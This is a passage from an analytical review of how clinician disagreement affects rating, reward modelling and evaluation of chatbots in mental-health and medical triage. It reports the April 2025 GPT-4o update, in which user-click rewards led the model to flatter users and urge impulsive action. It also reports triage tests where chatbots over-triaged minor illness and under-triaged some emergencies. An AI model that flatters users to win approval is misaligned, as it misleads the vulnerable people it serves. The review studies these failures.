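| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
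| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

A single psychiatrist's ratings had poor reliability on every factor, and averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability only to fair at best. Reliability was lowest for boundaries, which covers whether the answer makes clear what an AI system can't do and when the user needs a professional. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2 on boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

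### Three approaches to a good answer

Interviews after the ratings suggested why the raters disagreed. Rater A put safety first and began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and pointed out that a safe answer can be so cold that the user closes the chat. Rater C emphasised culture, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another.

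In the interviews, the raters also explained their scores on boundaries. Rater C gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent clinical philosophies, and that more training wouldn't remove the disagreement.

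The rubric may have caused part of this split, however. Its description of a score of 2 combines two faults, leaving out a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role, plus a recommendation of professional care where warranted. An answer that recommends a therapist, diagnoses nothing and never says it comes from an AI fits neither description. Rater C apparently went by the missing disclaimer and Rater A by the sensible referral. They disagree about whether an AI must say that it is one, but a rubric that scored disclosure and overstepping separately would have let them agree on what the text contained.

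### How far the result reaches

Jafari and colleagues seem to have misread the harm scores. In their results section, they take a high score to mean more potential harm, and infer that Rater C found the answers more dangerous than the other raters did. But in their methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, and the rubric in the appendix, which the psychiatrists saw as they worked, defines a 5 for severity as no foreseeable harm. Rater C therefore saw less danger in the answers than A or B did. C's reputation as the strictest rater is also based only on the scores for boundaries and empathy. C's average across the other six factors was 4.01, higher than B's 3.82.

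In the paper's table, the psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about answers that might reinforce hallucinations than about those on suicide or self-harm, although the paper claims that suicide and self-harm answers divided them most. The mean absolute deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around their average, was 0.602 for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest value. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The claim has better support from the ten most disputed answers, seven of which concerned suicide or self-harm.

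Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three psychiatrists can't represent the profession, and they call their result an existence proof. All three trained in the United States. Only one psychiatrist holds each orientation, so the ratings can't show whether C's scores reflect a cultural approach to psychiatry or C's own habits. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individual raters being inconsistent.

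The ICC can be low even when raters' disagreements are modest. If most of the answers are fairly good, V(answers) is small, and modest differences between raters will be large by comparison. The typical deviation here was about half a point.

The psychiatrists also never compared answers with one another, although reward models usually learn from such comparisons. This form of ICC counts a difference in generosity as disagreement, but a rater who always gives one point less than a colleague would rank the answers in the same order. Differences in generosity can also explain the negative alpha for boundaries. If one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, alpha is about −1, although neither has placed any answer above another. On boundaries, the psychiatrists mostly used different parts of the scale, and the slightly positive ICC indicates that they did not, on the whole, reverse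 one another's order. Rankings of the same answers might therefore have agreed better, or might have produced many ties, because C gave almost everything a 2.

### What 75% agreement is worth

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an agreement rate that looks much better. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers involving serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable or undesirable.

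Both results can be right. A question with two options hides differences of degree, since psychiatrists who give an answer 4 and 5 would probably both call it desirable. Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each call 80% of answers desirable. If their judgements were unrelated, both would say "desirable" for 64% of answers and "undesirable" for 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. If each clinician instead called half of the answers desirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.50.

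OpenAI's post doesn't report what share of answers the clinicians called desirable, so readers can't tell which case is closer. It calls the reliability "fair", which means 0.40 to 0.59 on the ICC scale Jafari and colleagues used but 0.21 to 0.40 on a common kappa scale.

Preference pairs avoid this problem. The order of the two answers is arbitrary, so chance agreement is about 50% if annotators can't declare a tie. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group hired for testing about 77%. Those rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55. But OpenAI had chosen the training annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, so experts who weren't selected that way might agree less often.

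*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a much larger sample of expert judgements, made up of 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders. Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so the kappa is only about 0.36. Clinicians often disagree this much about patients too. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

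Differences in physicians' general strictness explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The 2.4% measures only general strictness, so a physician who is strict about disclaimers and lenient about everything else would barely affect it. It therefore need not conflict with the psychiatrists' ratings, where one person's standard dominated a whole factor. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for differences in how physicians applied each criterion, the share explained by the criterion itself fell by half.

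### What a reward model makes of a split

Suppose ten psychiatrists compare two answers to a user in distress. Answer X reminds the user that it comes from an AI, and answer Y doesn't. Six psychiatrists prefer X and four prefer Y. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these votes best when X's reward exceeds Y's by

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

The reward model would learn the same gap if all ten psychiatrists were nearly indifferent and each chose X six times out of ten. Either answer would then satisfy everyone. If the experts are instead split into two camps, four in ten will object to X every time, and the reward contains no sign of that split.

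Reinforcement learning then increases the majority's advantage. If the old model gave X and Y equally often, the new odds of X over Y are (0.6/0.4) raised to the power 1/β, where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. With β at 1, the model gives X 60% of the time, matching its share of the votes. With β at 0.1, it gives X 98% of the time. A developer who pools labels as a compromise may therefore get a model that almost always gives the majority's answer.

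Averaging scores also distorts the disagreement, because the average can represent a judgment that neither psychiatrist made. When Rater A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means that the answer has a partial disclaimer and is mildly over-directive.

Adding raters would make the average more stable but would not solve this problem. If the ICC for boundaries held for psychiatrists in general, a developer would need about 32 of them per answer to raise the average's reliability to 0.75. The developer would then know the profession's average opinion quite precisely, but that average could still be a standard that no psychiatrist holds.

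### Clearer rules and narrower questions

Clinicians agreed much more closely on a similar subject in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), with an alpha of 0.77. After training, six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They completed a form with 30 defined items, which classified the chatbot's behaviour on five dimensions as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. The worst fault decided the category.

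The form includes a rule for the question Raters A and C disagreed on. Under it, a chatbot that never tells or reminds the user that it is an AI counts as suboptimal, with low potential for harm. A clinician who thinks the reminder is unnecessary can still record that it is missing.

*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used even narrower questions. Annotators checked answers to people in crisis against five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer asked about self-harm. After a pilot with 100 examples, they reached a kappa of 0.697. Annotators could discuss unclear cases and take difficult ones to experts, so their judgements may not have been fully independent. The paper describes the comparison as between experts and annotators in one place and between pairs of annotators in another.

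The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. The corrected figures for InstructGPT and HealthBench, and the raw agreement for the suicide-risk study, were calculated from the published rates.

| Study | Judgement | Raw agreement between two raters | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clinicians | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77% | Not published |
| InstructGPT's annotators | Which answer is better | 73–77% | About 0.45–0.55 |
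| HealthBench physicians | Criterion met or not | 77.5% | About 0.36 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Four categories, 30-item form | 83% | 0.77 |
| Cai and colleagues | Five yes-or-no criteria | Not given | 0.697 |

Raw agreement varies little across these studies, but agreement corrected for chance varies a great deal. The clinicians in the suicide-risk study used their four categories fairly evenly, so their 83% agreement was far above the roughly 28% expected by chance.

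Even so, the three clinicians did not all agree on 25% of the ratings, and on 34% of those about guiding users to human care. In the most common type of disagreement between two clinicians, which made up 27.5% of disagreements, one chose best practice and the other chose high potential for harm. So detailed rules made disagreement rarer, but the disagreements that remained were often severe.

The form may not be the only reason the six clinicians agreed. They all worked for Spring Health, which also employed the researchers, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations. The conversations also apparently differed more in quality than the psychiatrists' 360 answers did, which makes agreement easier. A shared rule produces consistent labels whether or not the rule is good, so someone still has to decide whether a missing reminder is a minor fault.

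HealthBench gives another reason for caution, because its physicians also answered yes-or-no questions about written criteria but agreed far less than the annotators in the Chinese study. The type of criterion could explain the difference. Anyone can check whether an answer asks about self-harm, while many HealthBench criteria require a judgement about what is appropriate. Physicians disagreed more when a criterion's wording was more value-laden, but the wording and the lengths of the criterion and the answer together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. A direct test would have the same psychiatrists rate the same answers with both kinds of form.

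### Supplying the missing facts

In HealthBench, disagreement also depended on how much the physicians knew about the case. A separate group of physicians had labelled each prompt as having uncertainty that more information could resolve (such as a missing fact or an ambiguous phrase), only uncertainty in medicine itself, or no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement on 28.0% of cases with resolvable uncertainty, 13.4% of those with only medical uncertainty and 13.2% of those with none. Physicians apparently disagree more when they have to guess the patient's circumstances than when they discuss an open medical question.

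Rater B described the same difficulty to Jafari and colleagues. A reply that is perfect for one patient may harm another, so B had to imagine who was receiving it, knowing that a colleague might imagine someone else. Some of the disagreements that seemed philosophical may have arisen because the three psychiatrists pictured different patients. Annotation guidelines could state the user's age, country and access to care, or ask for a separate judgement for each likely user.

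The gain would probably be modest. The uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and they were not randomly assigned, so prompts that lack facts may differ in other ways. A deployed model often has only the information in the prompt, so annotators must still judge some incomplete cases.

### Adjudication and larger panels

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudicating split votes would help. They argue that an adjudicator would force one expert to abandon a defensible philosophy, that long discussions produce conformity, and that there may be no correct answer to find. They base this argument on the interviews and didn't test adjudication.

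The suicide-risk study suggests that the choice of procedure sometimes hardly matters. One of the three clinicians rating each conversation was a psychologist, whose rating Bentley and colleagues also treated as an expert standard. The psychologist was outvoted in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits, so following the psychologist would give almost the same labels as a majority vote. On the psychiatrists' boundaries ratings, by contrast, the choice of adjudicator would largely determine the labels. A model trained on Rater A's verdicts would learn that a referral is enough, while one trained on Rater C's would learn that almost every answer needs a disclaimer.

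Small panels can also hide disagreement within a profession. Suppose 60% of a profession prefers X and 40% prefers Y. A panel of three will be unanimous 28% of the time, and a majority will choose Y 35% of the time. A developer could not tell from either result how divided the profession was.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used a far larger panel, made up of people without clinical training. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups. Each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104.

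Which group agreed most depended on how agreement was measured. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters were the most likely to choose their own group's most popular response. A finding that one group is more consistent than another therefore means little unless readers know how consistency was calculated.

Removing poor raters from an expert panel could also discard ratings that an expert had a reason for giving. One sign of poor work was giving every conversation the same label. Rater C came close to doing that on boundaries, and an automatic check might have discarded those ratings as careless, because C's reason for them emerged only in an interview.

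### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A developer can also keep every rater's vote and train a model to predict the votes of different groups or individuals separately. According to Aroyo and colleagues, Davani and colleagues built a model that uses a shared network to predict each rater's label, and it did better at subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. This supports modelling raters separately when classifying text, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained this way would give better answers.

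Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to declare their clinical framework before they start, so that each rating is recorded with the approach behind it. A crisis line could then give more weight to ratings from clinicians whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for developers of a general chatbot, who can't know whether the next user will be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Declared frameworks also need checking against the ratings, since two psychiatrists who both put safety first may still disagree about disclaimers.

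Another approach gives each answer a range of plausible scores instead of a single reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses it to address "hidden context", meaning influences on people's choices that the training data doesn't record. For the answers that split ten psychiatrists six to four, the range could be wide if opinion is divided and narrow if everybody is nearly indifferent. The developer could then choose an answer that few experts consider dangerous, even if another has a slightly higher average score.

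Jafari and colleagues also recommend treating strong disagreement as a signal for more cautious behaviour or human review. This is straightforward when several experts have already rated an answer, but for new answers a model has to predict the disagreement, and attempts to do this on HealthBench had little success. Borgohain and Mariathas measured how often a predictor would rank a disputed case above an undisputed one, where guessing scores 0.5. Simple features such as text length scored 0.58, and numerical representations of the full text scored 0.485. Other researchers reached 0.78 for disagreements over eye scans, so prediction can work better in other settings. But with tools like the ones tried on HealthBench, a developer would miss many of the medical conversations on which physicians would disagree.

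## What deployed systems show

Developers' accounts of commercial chatbots, and outsiders' tests of the released products, are good evidence of how these systems behave but much weaker evidence of why. Developers change many things in each release and seldom publish the comparisons they make along the way, whereas researchers running an experiment can train two versions of a model that differ in only one respect.

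### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

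The post also explains that OpenAI trained its ChatGPT models at the time by fine-tuning a model on ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and then running reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. These covered whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data.

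Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest weight on users' clicks could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and the clicks favour the flattering one by 0.6. If the clicks supply a fifth of the total reward, the candid answer still leads by

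0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36

Suppose also that the old model gave the two answers equally often, and that β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. After training, the flattering answer would appear in about 1 reply in 400 without the clicks and about 1 in 38 with them. The candid answer has the higher combined reward in both cases, so a developer who checked only which answer scored higher would miss the increase in flattery.

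Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also had experienced model designers, who knew the Model Spec well, talk with each new model at length. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

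OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it largely measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to produce answers people liked. The designers judged the model partly against written rules that discourage sycophancy, so their misgivings were more independent evidence than another favourable user rating would have been.

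OpenAI still considers the clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI did not publish results for a version trained without the clicks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery they caused. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

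### Clinicians and the October 2025 update

The same post acknowledges that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, or giving general advice. OpenAI does not say how many did each job or how many ideal responses they wrote, so many of the 170 could have written nothing that was used to train the model.

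OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of a sensitive conversation and what ideal and undesired answers look like. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that harms the user's well-being or displaces their relationships or obligations. The taxonomies serve much the same purpose as annotation guidelines. Outside mental health experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies.

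In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. In the approved reply, the model takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a breathing exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. An annotator who rewarded only sympathy might prefer a reply that agreed about the aircraft, so the guide has to distinguish comforting the user from confirming the belief.

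OpenAI reported the results in three ways.

| Subject | Non-compliant answers in estimated production traffic | Undesired answers in clinicians' ratings | Automated compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% before, 97% after |
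| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | GPT-4o | Previous GPT-5 model |

The production figures come from real use, which makes them the most relevant to users and the hardest to measure. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector scans a million messages, of which 100 show such signs. It finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. About 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged messages would then be false alarms, and a small change in the detector could considerably alter the estimated failure rate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers.

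The second column shows clinicians' ratings of the new model compared with GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. GPT-4o is older than the first release of GPT-5, so some of the improvement may come from that release rather than the October update.

The automated scores come from more than 1,000 conversations on each subject, chosen because they were likely to draw bad answers, so the failure rate doesn't directly measure how often ordinary users get a bad answer. The failure rate implied by the scores fell from 73% to 8% for psychosis and mania, a relative drop of 89%. It fell by 61% for suicide and self-harm and by 94% for emotional reliance.

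Those cuts are larger than the ones in the clinicians' ratings, especially for psychosis and emotional reliance. The different baselines might explain the gap, or the model may have learned OpenAI's taxonomies better than it learned what clinicians want. The taxonomies guided both the training and the automated grading, so a mistake in them would improve the score while making the answers worse.

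Automated grading can follow an expert standard closely. In the suicide-risk study with the 30-item form, Bentley and colleagues found that a model's ratings agreed with the clinicians' consensus (alpha = 0.81) about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. This supports using a model to apply a form clinicians have tested, but it cannot show that the form is right. OpenAI's post doesn't include a comparable figure for its graders.

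Even if the improvement is as large as reported, the share due to the clinicians' ideal responses is unknown. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. It says its production figure for suicide and self-harm covers a period when it introduced additional safeguards along with the new model. To isolate the effect of the clinicians' writing, the company would have needed to train a second model without it, on otherwise identical data, and have clinicians compare the two.

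OpenAI has since added mental health and emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests it runs before a release, according to the GPT-5.1 system card from November 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained that the card reveals very little about what OpenAI's internal benchmarks test beyond names such as "mental health". Outsiders can therefore compare scores from one model to the next but cannot judge whether the questions are good.

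### Anthropic's training for users' well-being

In December 2025, Anthropic described how it trains Claude to respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It uses reinforcement learning to reward appropriate answers, and generally determines what is appropriate from people's feedback on how Claude should act and from data it generates based on its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations. Anthropic does not say how much of each kind of data it uses or how many of these experts are clinicians.

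It does publish weak results along with strong ones. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear suicide or self-harm risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Longer conversations about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 86% | 78% | Not given |
| Continuing a real conversation about mental health struggles | 36% | 91% | 73% | Not given |
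| Correcting course after possible sycophancy | Not given | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

Opus 4.1, the oldest of the four models, handled single messages almost perfectly but responded appropriately in just over half of the longer scenarios. An ideal response to one message, like the physician's reply to the man with chest pressure, doesn't train a model to recognise when a conversation has slowly gone wrong. Testing only single messages would also have shown hardly any difference between Opus 4.1 and its successors.

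For the last two rows, Anthropic had the newer models continue real conversations that users had held with older Claude models and shared through a feedback button. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it hard to change direction. The test measures whether a model can recover from another model's mistakes. Users of a new model will rarely need it to do this.

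Anthropic attributes the low scores on sycophancy to a trade-off between friendliness and disagreement. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more but found that this could seem excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5, which scored lower. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad answers, so some may have needed little correction. The results also appear to depend as much on the test as on the model. In a separate test, with one Claude model playing the user and another grading, the three newer models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1, where lower is better.

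Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, which contains guidance on sensitive conversations. The scores therefore reflect training more directly than OpenAI's production figures do. They still can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the data Anthropic generated, and successive models differ in many other ways.

An outside assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, was more critical. It tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources and did not drop the matter even if they tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media nevertheless recommended that teenagers not use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support, because it could not reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer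 someone elsewhere. Anthropic requires users to be 18 or over, so the assessment concerns people who are not allowed accounts. But the criticism is about timing across a conversation, where Claude also had the most room for improvement in Anthropic's own tests.

### ChatGPT Health and the Mount Sinai test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and fitness apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years, an average of about 2,300 times each. The feedback helped shape how urgently the model advises people to see a clinician, the main decision in the chest-pain example.

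OpenAI says this physician-led approach is built directly into the model, but it does not say how much of the physicians' feedback was used for training and how much only for testing. OpenAI evaluates the model with the physicians' HealthBench rubrics, so much of their work could have gone into testing alone.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a barrier to care such as poor insurance, and whether a friend or relative had offered a misleading opinion. This gave 16 variants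 of each of the 60 cases, and 960 answers.

Every prompt included an instruction to choose one of four urgency levels. Three physicians had decided the correct level beforehand, and for half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results concern the other half, where only one level was correct.

| Correct advice | Cases | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
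|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | Impossible |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | Impossible | 51.6% |

Accuracy was much higher at the middle levels of urgency, at 93.0% for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who should see one within 24 to 48 hours.

The 51.6% figure, which became the best-known result, is based on two medical conditions: an asthma attack that an inhaler had not relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health underrated the asthma in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In one asthma answer, it identified a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

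Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the model underrated none of them in 128 answers. Including these answers would lower the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither this rate nor the original one estimates how often the model under-triages real users, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions. The contrast between the two sets of cases is more informative than either rate, since the model recognised emergencies that fit a familiar description but had trouble with an illness that was getting worse and did not yet look dramatic.

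The over-triage rate for minor illnesses was 34.4% when the description included test results and 95.3% when it contained only symptoms. The model sent none of these patients to an emergency department. One patient had had a sore throat for three days. If the prompt included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, the model always advised him to stay at home. Without the result, it usually told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly to check for strep. The researchers counted this as an error because the correct level of care was the same in both versions. But the test result was the best reason for staying at home, and many physicians would have wanted it too.

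A misleading comment from a friend or relative changed the advice more often in borderline cases, raising the share of altered recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most altered recommendations stayed within the range the physicians accepted. A direct way to train against this would be to use pairs of prompts that differ only in such a comment and have the same ideal response.

The test also exposed a fault in ChatGPT's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. In the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 variants when the prompt gave only his symptoms, and in none when the prompt also included normal laboratory results. The banner is a platform feature, separate from the text of the answer, so better ideal responses would not necessarily have fixed the fault.

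### Objections to the test

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. Anonymous reviewers had raised similar points in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026). One doubted that patients would write prompts like the study's and suggested letting the model answer freely. Another expected people with a real emergency to call an ambulance rather than consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some users would consult it anyway, and that the model would probably do worse on real messages, which are less complete than the study's cases.

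Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues in Australia then tested how much the format mattered. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), they gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 60 cases, without the variations in race, sex and so on. They kept the medical facts constant but rewrote some prompts in a patient's voice and let the models answer some prompts freely instead of choosing a letter. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free answers, sorting them into the four levels. The table shows how often the four emergency cases were rated below "go to the emergency department now".

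| Prompt | One of four letters | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Letting the models respond freely made their measured results worse, though critics of forced answers might have expected an improvement. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they withdrew this as a general claim.

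The 50% figure makes the free answers look more alarming than they were. For a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges scored the main recommendation, so they counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who reviewed two of the free answers to the emergency cases considered both safe. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

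This is a problem for training as well as testing. If a reward depends on assigning each answer to one of four levels, a sensible conditional plan can receive the same score as a plain instruction to wait two days. A rubric could avoid this by giving separate credit for naming the emergency signs and for telling the patient what to do if they appear.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use ChatGPT Health in their region, so their replication does not rule out the problems reported with it. Each format also produced new answers, so a change in the score could reflect a change in the advice, the scoring, or both. Scores on the symptom-only asthma case were poor in every format, and their clinician doubted that it was an emergency. The three Mount Sinai physicians had agreed closely on the correct levels, with a kappa of 0.90, but they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled.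 Some of the dispute is therefore about the right answer, and training could not have made the model satisfy both groups on that.

### Tests of later models

Psychiatric emergencies produced a different pattern of errors. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested models from eight developers on 112 invented cases, again with four levels of urgency. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), but each time they still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 errors, 763 overrated the urgency. They did worst with patients who needed an assessment within a week, rating only 19.6% of those cases correctly.

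When the chatbots missed an emergency, they had often identified that the patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but assigned a less urgent level because the patient had not expressed suicidal intent or become violent. The asthma answers at Mount Sinai followed similar reasoning. In both cases, the absence of one well-known danger sign outweighed the danger signs that were present. Expert annotators could write ideal responses for patients like these, whereas another hundred examples of obvious emergencies would probably teach the models little.

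Fifty clinicians also rated the psychiatric cases, and pairs of them chose the same level 63% of the time. The chatbots' under-triage rate was 8.1% on cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians called emergencies, so the main result does not depend heavily on who set the standard.

Two of the researchers work for Microsoft AI, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings as part of its product development. The researchers tested models from several of Microsoft's competitors but none from Microsoft. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the patients' messages. The messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, though people in crisis rarely write so thoroughly.

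Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families and found that the newer models were not reliably better. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro and 6.8 for Grok, but fell by 5.4 for Claude Sonnet and 2.7 for GPT-5. Both GPT-5 models recognised the same share of emergencies. OpenAI had done a great deal of clinical work between those two releases, but much of it concerned how the model talks to people in distress, which this test did not score.

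A more recent OpenAI model did considerably better on breathing problems than ChatGPT Health had on asthma. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the risk in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk respiratory questions, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The questions and scoring differ from the Mount Sinai study's, so comparing the two rates doesn't directly measure progress.

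OpenAI reports even better figures from its internal evaluations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* covers the feature's later release to all US users. Ashley Alexander, who leads OpenAI's health products, said the latest GPT-5 models recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should have, and avoided recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. She was answering a question about a Florida man's lawsuit, which claims that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung.

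A model can handle 99% of both emergencies and non-emergencies correctly and still make far more mistakes of one kind than the other. If 1 in 1,000 health questions describes an emergency, then among a million questions the model would miss up to 10 of the 1,000 emergencies and send about 10,000 other people to hospital unnecessarily. A developer who retrained the model to catch the last 10 would have to monitor unnecessary visits closely, because a small increase in caution could add thousands.

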